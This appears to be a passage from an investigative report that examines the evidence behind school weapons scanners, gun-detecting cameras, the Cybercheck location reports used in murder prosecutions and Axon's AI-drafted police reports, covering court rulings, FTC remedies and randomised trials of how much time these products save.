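In Utah, the Granite School District pays $280,000 for a four-year lease, or $70,000 a year, and another $250,000 a year for guards. A district that compared only equipment prices would therefore miss most of the cost. Granite sends pupils' laptops through on a conveyor and calls staffing its "biggest pain point". In neighbouring Salt Lake City, the board stopped paying for the staff, and only one high school still uses the scanners. Neither district gave the cost of screening the same pupils with metal detectors, so these figures can't disprove the claim of a 70% saving.

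A scanner whose alerts are usually wrong can still be useful, because in the example above it lets guards search 401 people instead of 10,000. Cera and Koppelman report that in one week of November 2024 Evolv scanners flagged guns that pupils were bringing into schools in Illinois, Kentucky and Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh school did not confiscate the gun, though the scanner had flagged it. A guard who has opened hundreds of bags and found laptops may well search the next one less carefully, but nobody has established that this was the reason in Pittsburgh.

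### What the FTC could do about it

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but it does not test or approve products like Express before they are sold. Its settlement with Evolv became a court order on 5 December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms.

The order permanently bans Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI. Evolv may make claims on these subjects if it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, meaning evidence that qualified people gathered and evaluated objectively, by methods their profession generally accepts. The ban covers everything the company sells, not only Express. Evolv must keep records for ten years, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check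 on it.

This standard is stricter than the one Evolv had allegedly been meeting, but Evolv's own employees can run the tests if they are qualified and objective, and the company need not publish the results. The order also has little effect on vague promises. IPVM, the security-testing outlet, has collected Evolv's slogans, which changed from a promise to "end the active shooter and terrorist threat" to "creating safer experiences". It is hard to say what evidence could prove the second slogan false.

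The order also let schools and districts cancel their contracts if they had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, and gave them 60 days to decide after Evolv notified them. It excluded any customer that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. These customers had presumably been able to see how Express performed, or had liked it enough to buy more. But a school running a pilot mainly learns about false alarms, which happen every morning, so it could have been just as misled about missed weapons.

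Evolv paid no penalty, and schools got no refund for the time they had already used the scanners, mainly because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC had brought its case against Evolv under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. For years the agency had also used that section to recover money, but the Court ruled unanimously that it could not, because an injunction stops present or future conduct and does not repay past losses. Section 19 of the Act does allow refunds, but usually only after longer proceedings.

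Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the case but objected to giving schools the right to cancel. Their contracts had no cancellation clause, so a school that left early would normally owe the remaining fees. Excusing those fees, she argued, rewrote the contracts and amounted to a refund. She gave the example of a car buyer whom a dealer tricks into a service contract. If the FTC could cancel that contract by injunction, she thought, the Supreme Court's limit would mean little.

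Ferguson considered the point close but disagreed. He reasoned that a customer deceived into a contract by a material misrepresentation can cancel it. If Evolv kept enforcing such contracts, it was continuing the deception, and an order to stop would apply only to future conduct. Full cancellation would also have refunded the schools' earlier payments, which this order did not do. His reading gives the FTC a useful remedy against long subscriptions, but no ruling in a contested case has confirmed it, and the remedy here depended on Evolv's agreement.

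The remedy also came late. Evolv disclosed the FTC's inquiry in October 2023, a year after the stabbing, and the order followed 14 months later. In the meantime, the Baltimore city schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv.

### Why most schools stayed

Evolv (2025) announced when the period closed that five of the 65 eligible customers had cancelled. They had 24 of the 237 scanners involved, worth about $445,000 a year to the company. All five asked to keep using them until the end of the school year. Four of the customers that stayed bought ten more scanners in total. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2024 accounts, Evolv said it had to refund fees prepaid for the cancelled periods, but that the sums were immaterial.

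Some customers were satisfied. The Wyoming Valley West district in Pennsylvania, which could have cancelled its contract, instead increased its number of Evolv scanners by half, and its safety coordinator said Evolv had outperformed the alternatives. Lawrence Fernandez, the security director of the Madera district in California, told Cera and Koppelman that the FTC's case "doesn't mean anything to us because we work with Evolv every day". Before buying the scanners, he had police officers walk through them with "every weapon imaginable".

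Fernandez's test costs little and can measure how many weapons the scanners miss, which is hard to see in daily use, because the testers know how many weapons went through. The test has to use the sensitivity setting that the school will use every morning, since scanners that catch weapons on a high setting may miss them on a low one. Fernandez himself said that some small knives could get through on lighter settings. Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to test independently and to talk to other users, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

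Other districts pointed to falling numbers of weapons. In Prince William County, Virginia, the scanners found no guns in their first school year, and finds of other weapons fell by 72%. Alexandria, also in Virginia, reported 71% fewer weapons incidents during its pilot. Pupils may have stopped bringing weapons because they expected to be caught, but scanners that missed weapons would also produce fewer finds. Neither district had similar schools without scanners to compare with. In Alexandria's survey of nearly 1,900 people, 47% wanted to keep the scanners and 33% did not.

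Keeping the contract was also easier for a school that had doubts. Cancelling would not recover the money already spent, and the school would need another way to screen pupils by the autumn. An official who removed the scanners would risk blame for the next weapon that got in. An administrator in Dorchester County wrote in an email about the false alarms that "Doing nothing was NOT an option". The low number of cancellations is therefore weak evidence that the scanners work as Evolv advertised.

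### Evolv in 2026

Evolv has kept growing despite the case. Evolv (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $43.8 million, up 34% from a year earlier. It also reported 70 new customers and a net loss of $9.3 million. It had about 9,200 scanners in use by August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

Evolv's shareholders have had more legal redress than the schools that bought its product, as in the AllHere case. In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to shareholders who said it had misled them about its main product, testing, contracts and accounting. That is about 9% of the most they could have claimed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that month and set a final hearing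 for 24 September, according to *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action* by Kessler Topaz, the investors' lawyers.

### Cameras that look for guns

ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, sells software that looks for guns in footage from school security cameras. Software of this kind compares shapes in the footage with images of firearms it has learned from. When it finds a likely match, it sends the picture to an analyst at ZeroEyes's own operations centre, who decides whether to raise the alarm. The company is to cover four schools with nearly 2,000 pupils in Glassboro, New Jersey, where a confirmed gun can trigger alerts on phones and screens within seconds, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5.

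A camera cannot detect a gun in a backpack, so it gives no warning until someone takes the gun out. A scanner may find the hidden gun but does little against an attacker who walks in firing. A camera could save time in that case, though people nearby may call the police just as quickly.

The false-alarm problem is worse for cameras, because the software checks their pictures all day and visible guns are extremely rare in schools. Suppose a school has 100 cameras and the software checks one picture a second from each for ten hours, or 3.6 million pictures a day. Even if it wrongly flags only one picture in a million, the school gets three or four false alerts a day, and perhaps 650 in a school year. A person has to check each alert, and the result has to reach everyone who might act on it.

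Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, used gun-detection software from Omnilert, a competitor of ZeroEyes. One evening in October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him. The principal told families that the district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but she had not realised this when she reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support.

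Omnilert said it regretted what had happened but that its process had worked as intended, because the software had flagged a possible gun for people to check quickly. That fairly describes what the software did, and the school, not Omnilert, called the police. But a school buys the whole process, including the alert, the check and the police response. The human check correctly identified the mistake, yet police still handcuffed a pupil. As in the Toledo licence plate case, the vendor could blame the people who acted on its product's error.

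States have also influenced which company schools buy from. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported on a Kansas budget bill, then awaiting the governor's decision, that would offer schools up to $5 million in grants for gun-detecting camera software. To qualify, the software had to be patented, hold a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology, already be in use in at least 30 states and recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm. ZeroEyes, which had promoted these conditions to the legislators writing the budget, was the only company that met them all.

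These conditions might keep inexperienced companies out of schools, but they are weak evidence of how well the software detects guns. A count of states measures sales, a patent shows that an invention is new, and a list of firearm types does not show how often the software recognises them in a dim corridor. The federal designation is a weak guide too, since Evolv Express also holds it. The conditions would have shut out a competitor with fewer errors but customers in only 20 states. Setting a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum detection rate, measured in the same independent test for every vendor, would have protected schools better and left them a choice of vendors.

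Glassboro is one of several New Jersey districts using AI cameras. Newark has signed a $12 million contract for 7,700 cameras to watch its 44,000 pupils. Not all AI cameras look for guns, and districts can use them to flag behaviour such as vaping. The state's General Assembly has passed a bill, and sent it to the Senate, that would require districts to adopt clear rules for AI surveillance, notify parents and post signs in schools. Its sponsors are mainly concerned with privacy, and the provisions that New Jersey 101.5 describes would not require anyone to test the systems' accuracy.

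## Cybercheck reports in murder cases

Global Intelligence, a little-known Canadian company, sold police detectives Cybercheck reports that gave a suspect's location months or years earlier. Prosecutors used some of them in murder cases. These claims were harder to test than a weapons scanner, which a school can check by carrying a knife through it. Some buyers privately doubted the reports, but defence lawyers showed in court how little evidence supported them.

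### What Global Intelligence sold

A detective entered the basic facts of a case into a web portal and later received a short report. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, has testified that the software produced the report without human involvement. He said it used only open-source data, which anyone can find without a warrant, and ran that data through more than 700 algorithms. It used the results to build a "cyber profile", his term for the names, email addresses, phone numbers and other online identifiers that together single out one person. The report listed a Wi-Fi device near the crime scene that the profile had supposedly contacted, with the time and an accuracy percentage.

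Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) found that Cybercheck cost as little as $309 a case. The city of Akron, Ohio, agreed to pay $25,000 for 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence" starting in April 2022, according to a 2024 NBC News report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Sales staff also offered to run cases for free. They mentioned high-profile cases that Cybercheck had supposedly helped solve, but did not name the cases.

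Prosecutors in a New York case said that by 2023 nearly 300 agencies in 40 states had used the software in nearly 8,000 cases. Mosher said under oath in November 2022 that 345 agencies had used it, for about 24,000 searches since 2017. One case can involve several searches, but that does not explain why the earlier count has more agencies.

### What the method would require

For a Cybercheck report to be right, three things have to be true, and investigators ran into trouble with each of them.

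1. The accounts in the profile belong to the suspect. In one Akron case, a report listed the same email address for both defendants. An Ohio state investigator served a warrant on an email provider for an account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, and the provider replied that the account had never existed.
2. The Wi-Fi device was near the scene. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where a report had placed a router. The resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never had a router by that name.
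3. The suspect's phone or computer contacted the device at the stated time. Rob Lee, a specialist in open-source investigation at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Wired that an analyst could learn this only by intercepting the signal or by getting into the device or the network's logs. None of that is public, and access to it takes a search warrant.

Public maps of Wi-Fi networks show where routers are, but not which phones passed them. The delay between the crime and the report makes the claim even harder to believe. One Akron report came two years after the shooting, and home routers rarely keep logs that long. A New York report concerned a killing in 2003, when few mobile phones had Wi-Fi, so it would have had to rely on some other kind of trace.

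When Wired asked how the software could know about these contacts, an unnamed employee replied that there was "no specific single source of information". Mosher has testified that Cybercheck does not record where it finds its data, how it connects one item to another or how it calculates its accuracy figures. He said keeping everything would mean storing zettabytes, or trillions of gigabytes. But according to a defence filing, the search in one Akron case covered 1.1 petabytes, which would fit on about 55 large hard drives. The company could also have kept only the few items behind each finding, which would take up almost no space.

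Mosher also testified that a skilled investigator who started from a Cybercheck report would get exactly the same results. Defence experts in that Akron case tried to find the social media accounts the report cited but could not.

### Two reports on Phillip Mendoza

On 2 August 2020, shortly after 9 p.m., two men fired on a family getting out of a car in Akron. They wounded two adults and killed Tyree Halsell, who was 20 months old. Detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza and obtained warrants for his phone's location data from Sprint and for Google's records of devices near the scene, but neither company's data showed him or his devices there.

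In August 2022 the Akron police received a three-page Cybercheck report. It placed Mendoza's cyber profile near the shooting, at 1228 Fifth Avenue, in contact with two wireless devices after 9 p.m., and gave an accuracy of 93.13%. Prosecutors in Summit County, which includes Akron, charged him with murder.

Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, then noticed that the report placed Mendoza at the house on 20 August, 18 days after the shooting. A police employee had apparently typed 20 August instead of 2 August. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date that was otherwise identical, including the device addresses, the time of day, the length of the visit and the 93.13%.

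Global Intelligence stands by both reports and says it is "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at a location on another date. A neighbour or regular visitor could appear twice, but Mendoza would have had to arrive at the same time on both evenings, stay for exactly as long and receive the same score to two decimal places. More likely, the date did not affect the software's output. The police could have checked by entering a third date, preferably one when they knew Mendoza was somewhere else.

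Malarcik asked for a hearing on whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury. The prosecutors dropped the report two days before the hearing was due. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and was sentenced to at least 15 years. His plea suggests that the police had the right man, but it does not show that the report was right, since Cybercheck would have placed him at the same house on an evening when there was no shooting.

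### What a figure like 93.13% leaves out

An accuracy figure needs a test set, a collection of cases where the tester already knows the right answer. For Cybercheck, that would mean people whose location at a given time can be proved. The tester also has to decide what counts as an error, for example when the software places a person on the right street an hour too early, or correctly locates a phone that its owner had lent to a friend. The tester then has to count how often the software places people at a scene when they were elsewhere, and separately how often it misses people who were there. Global Intelligence has published none of this, so its percentages belong with advertising claims at the bottom of the ladder of evidence.

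Without those counts, even a true accuracy figure can be worthless. Suppose detectives submit the right suspect in nine cases out of ten. A program that always answered "he was there" would be 90% accurate and would usually agree with the other evidence. Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the Summit County prosecutor, defended Cybercheck by telling Wired that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had also found some of what it found. "Those things matched," he said. They would have matched the always-yes program's answers too. The strength of a Cybercheck report as evidence depends on how much more often the software places people at the scene when they were there than when they were not. If it places 93 of 100 people there in both situations, the report is no evidence.

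Mosher's figures also conflict. In November 2022 he testified that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 and that only one was wrong. If 93.13% were the chance that a report is right, 2,900 reports would contain about 200 errors. Even at 98.2%, the figure he gave in another Akron case, there would be about 50. Either the percentages do not measure the chance of being right, or he was not counting most of the errors. His count is also doubtful because in an unsolved murder nobody knows where the suspect was. As with ShotSpotter's 97%, searches may have been counted as correct when customers did not report an error.

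A police force could have tested Cybercheck properly for very little money by submitting 20 volunteers, each with a place and a time, when only ten had been at the place given. A program that always answered yes would get ten right, and one that guessed at random would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 tries. The sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, paid $11,000 for 20 cases, which would have covered the whole test, and the company's free trials might have covered part of it.

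### What the buyers noticed

Some buyers found problems. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, the state agency that helps local police, signed a $30,000 trial contract in August 2023 and submitted more than a dozen cases. Many of them produced no results and some leads came to nothing, so the bureau decided not to buy again. Yakima County stopped using the product. An analyst at the Mississippi Bureau of Investigation wrote that Cybercheck had supplied "completely false" information about suspects in a missing child case. Her agency found the child by other means.

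The analyst was writing in an informal email chain, which Wired obtained through a public records request, where investigators from different agencies compared their experiences of the product. Before the Ohio bureau tested Cybercheck itself and was disappointed, its staff had helped the company sell the product by introducing it to other police agencies. Gessner says the bureau's cybercrime unit also approved of Cybercheck when his office asked about it. His office asked the SANS Institute too, which said it did not do this kind of work. Lisa Borden, a prosecutor in Midland County, Texas, told Wired she had been curious about the new technology and wanted to "see how far we can get".

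Cybercheck may have been right about the location of Kayla Unbehaun, a girl abducted in 2017. The police in South Elgin, Illinois, received a report that placed her and her mother in Oregon. After a shop worker in North Carolina recognised the mother in 2023, the police learned that the pair had lived in Oregon until a few months earlier. However, naming a state is much easier than placing someone at an address at a particular minute, and one success is little evidence of how often Cybercheck is wrong. The report also did not help at the time, because it came without evidence and the police could not use it to get a search warrant.

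### What the defence lawyers found

Defence lawyers had more reason than Mosher's customers to check him, and they started with his sworn testimony. In April 2023 he told a court in Boulder County, Colorado, that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases involving child abuse images. The defence lawyer, Eric Zale, hired private investigators, who contacted the Canadian prosecutors. In one case the defendant, a relative of Mosher's, had pleaded guilty on the first day of the trial, and Mosher had never testified. In the other, the authorities had never charged the man he named. That August the Boulder prosecutors moved to dismiss their case without giving a public reason.

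Mosher also changed his account of whether Cybercheck had been peer-reviewed. He testified in two Akron cases that it had not, but in a third, in October 2023, he said the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed it. The judge ordered him to produce the study, and he sent a 47-page document that, according to NBC News, appears to be instructions for the software. The university said that it had not written the document, and that its research under a contract with the company was never peer-reviewed.

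Malarcik also demanded the source code, which Mosher has said runs to a million lines. Malarcik says experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines, for a program that searched public websites much as a person might use Google. This is a defence lawyer's account and nobody has published the code, but Mosher and the company did not answer Wired's questions about it.

The company says Mosher thought he had to list every kind of involvement in a court case, including statements he gave to investigators. It says other prosecutors saw the Canadian episode as "lost in translation". It also says that police work with specialists who reproduce its findings by hand, and that prosecutions go ahead only on evidence the agencies have verified.

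This would be a reasonable defence if police used Cybercheck reports only as tips, because detectives follow up weak tips every day. But Mosher went to court as an expert to vouch for the results, and prosecutors wanted juries to hear the percentages.

### How American courts test expert evidence

American judges use one of two main tests to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. New York uses the older one, from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 ruling. As Aguiar explains in *An Analysis of the Frye Standard*, the judge asks whether scientists in the field generally accept that the technique, properly performed, gives reliable results. Federal courts and many states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Under *Daubert*, the judge examines the method more directly, considering whether it can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how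 often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use and how widely the field accepts it.

Cybercheck does badly on all of these points. Outsiders cannot repeat a search when the company did not keep the data, its claim of peer review has been discredited, and its error rate is unknown.

A court can admit results from software whose code is secret. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the use of TrueAllele, which works out whose DNA is in a mixed sample, although its maker kept the code secret. Published studies had tested TrueAllele on mixtures of DNA from known people, a kind of test set that Cybercheck lacked. The maker's staff wrote many of these studies, so those were not independent evaluations, but other scientists could at least criticise them.

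Judges normally apply these tests only when one side asks. In New York, the side that wants a hearing must first show that the evidence is novel, and a lawyer's statement alone is not enough, according to *New York's Frye Test for Novel Scientific or Other Expert Evidence*. Courts also dislike such requests just before trial. A defendant may therefore need to pay an expert to get a hearing on the prosecution's expert.

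### The rulings in New York and Ohio

In 2023 a New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. The test for admitting such evidence is meant to put that burden on the side that wants to use it.

The Ohio rulings were about access to the software. In June 2023 a Summit County judge ordered prosecutors to give Cybercheck's software and algorithms to Javion Rankin, whom they had charged with aggravated murder. The prosecutors said they could not get the algorithms, and she excluded the report. Another judge did the same in the case of two brothers, Demonte and Demetrius Carr, after giving prosecutors 48 hours to comply.

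An appeals court reversed both decisions in September 2024, but it did not find Cybercheck reliable. FindLaw's *State v. Rankin* records that the judge in Rankin's case had tried to reproduce the report's results with her own Google searches, and judges may not investigate the facts themselves. In the Carr case, the court held that the judge should have tried a milder measure first. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Carr* (2024) notes that the defence had waited until two weeks before the trial to complain, and that nobody had subpoenaed Mosher or asked for a Daubert hearing. In another case, Mosher had offered to spend days showing defence experts how the software worked, but he refused to send it to them even under a protective order.

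The Carr prosecutors argued that they did not possess the code. Stanley and Yu of the ACLU had described police and prosecutors elsewhere making the same argument. The appeals court said there was a case for treating Cybercheck's code as available to the state, since only law enforcement could use the product, but it left the question open. If courts decide that such code is not available to the state, police can buy evidence from a company and leave the defence to pursue that company for the basis of the evidence.

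### How well courts work as a check

Courts can question a vendor under oath and order it to produce its studies, which buyers did not do. But Global Intelligence had been selling Cybercheck since about 2017, and the first known exclusions came in 2023.

New York state police arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald, citing Cybercheck's "cyber DNA", and he spent more than two years in jail. *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported messages between an investigator and Mosher showing that both knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. The court later excluded the Cybercheck evidence as unreliable. Holley's first trial ended without a verdict in April 2025, and a second jury acquitted him on 18 March 2026 (Gomez, 2026, *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial*). Police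 had other reasons to suspect him, including conflicting statements, so Cybercheck may not have been the only cause of his time in jail.

Whether Cybercheck evidence is challenged also depends on the defense lawyer. Lawyers for Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black did not contest it at the men's murder trials in Summit County. Juries convicted both men, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. No later ruling that overturns or changes either conviction has been found.

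Prosecutors can also avoid a ruling by withdrawing the report. In Texas, a report placed Sergio Cerna's profile in contact with a printer near where deputies found a murdered woman's body, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%. By the time of the Daubert hearing in January 2024, nobody could find the printer. Borden withdrew the report halfway through the hearing, before the defence could cross-examine Mosher, and a jury convicted Cerna without it. As of October 2024, that was the only Daubert hearing Cybercheck had faced. Withdrawal protects the defendant from the report in that case, but it leaves no decision for lawyers in other counties to cite.

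Most Cybercheck reports probably never came before a judge. Wired identified 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use Cybercheck at trial, or about one in 600 of the nearly 8,000 that New York prosecutors mentioned. Even if Wired missed many, the great majority of reports could have shaped an investigation without anyone testing them. More than nine in ten criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and a defendant who faces a report marked 98.2% may accept a deal before an expert has examined the report. No one has counted how often this happened. Software that drafts police reports may go untested even more easily, because an officer signs the text and testifies to it.

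In October 2024 the Summit County Sheriff's Office confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath. It has not announced a result, and no charge against him is publicly known. By then the county prosecutor's office had withdrawn Cybercheck from four murder cases, including Mendoza's. Gessner told Wired that the office was asking other companies whether they could do similar location work.

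## Axon's Draft One and AI-written police reports

Axon's Draft One turns audio from an officer's body camera into the first draft of a police report. Axon had an easier start than Global Intelligence, which had to win over detectives who had never heard of it. Axon already dominated the US police body camera market when it launched Draft One in April 2024, and it has contracts with 17,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* Axon advertises that Draft One halves report-writing time, but it saved no measurable time in the one published randomised trial.

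A police report is often the only official record of an incident. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (not the FTC commissioner in the Evolv case) explains that prosecutors rely on the report when they bring charges, judges when they decide whether to hold someone before trial, and lawyers when they negotiate a plea. A mistake in the report can therefore harm a suspect long before anyone testifies.

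### From recording to signed report

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man’s Hand*, and EFF, which studied Axon's manuals and police records, describe how an officer uses Draft One:

1. The body camera records the incident, and software turns the sound into a transcript. Draft One does not use the video.
2. The officer enters a few facts, such as the type of crime, how serious it was and whether it led to an arrest.
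3. Axon's software sends the transcript and these facts to a language model from OpenAI, along with Axon's own instructions. The model writes a narrative in a standard order that ends with the grounds for suspicion.
4. The officer corrects the draft. It contains bracketed gaps for details the microphone could not pick up, which the officer can fill in or delete. Axon says the software can also plant deliberate errors for the officer to find.
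5. The officer signs a statement that Draft One produced the report and that the text, after any edits, matches the officer's own recollection. The officer then pastes it into the department's records system.

Draft One works only from audio, so its drafts omit a shove or a gun on a table unless someone mentions it. Trainers in Manchester, New Hampshire, therefore taught officers to describe aloud what they see. Mike Collier, the assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, told the Daily Press (*Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports*, 2026) that this habit makes his officers better and their reports more accurate.

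### Adding AI to an existing contract

Axon started in 1993 as a maker of Tasers and later added body cameras, evidence storage and records software, according to Westword. A department with Axon cameras already stores its recordings with Axon, so Draft One can process them immediately, while a rival product would first need access. Draft One is also easy to add for departments that keep their reports in another company's system, because officers can insert the text there, as Police Magazine reported at the launch.

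The purchase can then become one line in a contract renewal, with no competing product for comparison. In Kennewick, Washington, the police department's contract for cameras and Tasers was expiring just as Axon expanded its range of AI products. The department liked the equipment, and the new contract would have cost about the same with or without AI, so it accepted the AI too but has not yet switched it on. That was a sensible choice for Kennewick, but it shows why a signed contract is poor evidence that a department wants or uses the software. Axon reported $750 million in bookings for its "AI Era" plan in 2025, about a tenth of its total bookings.

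The city council in Rialto, California, voted unanimously for a nine-year, $14.3 million package of AI-written reports, live translation, camera search and drones. As with San Diego's grading tool, one vote covered products that need quite different tests. In Pima County, Arizona, the sheriff's deputies' union helped defeat a ten-year, $45 million AI contract, partly because the money could have gone to hiring and keeping officers. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated, a claim the union's president called "absurd".

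The Grover Beach, California, police department tested Draft One in a pilot and found it too expensive at $65 per officer per month, according to New Times. Because Draft One was priced separately, the department had to decide what it was worth.

### How much time it saves

Buyers tend to treat three questions as one: whether Draft One saves time, whether its reports are accurate, and whether it changes what officers remember and write. Axon's sales claims mostly concern time. According to Futurism, Smith told Forbes in 2024 that if officers spent half the day on reports and Axon could halve that, it might free up 25% of their time. Axon's *More time for what matters* (2025) put report writing at up to 40% of an officer's time, and halving that would free at most 20%.

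Axon has also advertised a larger saving, an 82% cut in report-writing time reported by the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, suspected the figure was unreliable because it came from officers' own estimates. The Manchester police, who were about to try Draft One, asked him to evaluate it.

Adams and his colleagues, including Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant, ran the trial in spring 2024. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and published their analysis plan beforehand. They used the department's records system to measure the time between an officer opening and submitting each of 755 reports, so the result did not depend on anyone's impression. Earlier reports had taken 55 minutes on average. The researchers had no outside funding.

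In the planned analysis, the AI group was about 30 minutes faster per report, but the margin of error was nearly 80 minutes either way because a few reports with extremely long times distorted the averages. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of such cases, the AI group was 2% faster, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 20% faster to 20% slower. Without the longest 5% of reports, the AI group was three minutes slower, a difference that chance could easily explain. A comparison of 6,084 reports from a full year also showed no time saving.

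The trial's results are consistent with a modest time saving, but not with one near 50% in Manchester, let alone 82%. An officer who spent half the day on reports and cut that time by 20% would save 10% of the day, well short of Smith's 25%.

Draft One writes only the narrative. Officers still have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and many already used templates for common offences. If the narrative takes half of the total time, even a tool that writes it instantly and perfectly can save only half. Barter believes that data entry, along with checking and correcting the draft, used up whatever time the software saved.

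Yet about half of the officers who used Draft One said it had saved them time, Adams recalled in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the research institute RTI International. Barter thinks the work felt faster because it took less thought. Police chiefs who ask their officers whether the product works may therefore get a misleading answer.

This also weakens much of the favourable evidence. An Axon spokesperson told Proof News that the company's figures came from the experience of many agencies, and that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes a report, or 40% of Manchester's average, which is far less than 82% but still substantial. But these figures reflect the experience of satisfied users, without a comparison to similar officers who worked without the tool. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy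 ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of another drafting system, also found that officers estimated a saving of about 22 minutes a report, but again nobody timed them.

Evidence from other departments and tools also points away from large time savings. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, ended a three-month trial of Draft One without buying it because they saw no time savings, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Manchester dropped the product too. In England, *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire police used to write witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. The force's data implied 18.5 minutes of extra work per incident. But incidents were not randomly assigned to the tool, and the evaluators, who covered only its first version,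 called the evidence on productivity inconclusive. Officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties reported larger savings, while experienced writers spent longer correcting the drafts.

According to the ACLU, Adams concluded in 2026 that "there is not a single independent evaluation that supports the vendor claims". He ran much of the research himself. The one trial of Draft One tested the 2024 version in a single department, where officers were trained with a 17-minute video. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a new trial might find that the software saves time, but no known randomised trial has tested a later version. In a 2026 study that Adams cites, AI note-takers for doctors, which do a similar job, saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of appointments.

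Even with a better language model, officers would still have to do the data entry. Another Axon product, Form One, is meant to fill in the form fields for them. After seven months of testing it in Lafayette, Indiana, one officer wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the errors. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) includes the emails, which Forbes had obtained. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool.

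Even a small saving could justify the price. If an hour of an officer's time costs the city $50, Draft One at $65 a month pays for itself by saving 78 minutes. That takes four reports a month at Axon's figure of 22 minutes saved per report, or eight at 11 minutes. Eleven minutes is a fifth of Manchester's average time per report and about the largest saving the trial doesn't rule out. If Draft One saves no time, it won't pay for itself no matter how many reports officers write.

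### How accurate the reports are

In December 2025, an AI-generated police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. His body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," Sergeant Rick Keel said in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. The department was testing more than one product. WDBO attributes the mistake to Draft One, but Rude Vulture's *AI Used for Police Reports Hallucinates Officer’s “Transformation” Into a Frog* attributes it to a rival, Code Four. Keel still said the technology saved him six to eight hours a week.

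Plausible errors are more dangerous than absurd ones like the frog, which an officer would notice before signing the report. The Hertfordshire tool added that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked a witness's view, though the witness had said neither. A jury might well rely on such details. In another statement, an officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of a woman's hand as she called the emergency number. The AI version of the same interview said he took the phone and disconnected the call. The evaluators noted that invented details became rarer as the developers improved the tool, but they still considered small errors and omissions its biggest risk, because officers check statements under time pressure.

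In 2026 Adams et al. gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 sergeants and more senior officers, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. The reviewers did not know which reports involved AI and could not tell. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

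If there were no real difference, a gap in accuracy this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The reviewers scored six qualities, which makes it more likely that at least one gap this large would appear by chance, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. The AI reports also scored worse on the other five qualities, although scores from one reviewer tend to rise and fall together. The experiment measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers. Counting actual errors would require checking each statement against the recording, which a department could do for 50 incidents before buying the product.

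The approval rates are a reason to doubt that supervisors will catch errors. The reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in each group, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less complete. The similar rates also count against the suggestion by Adams and colleagues in 2024 that better drafts might save time later because sergeants would send fewer back.

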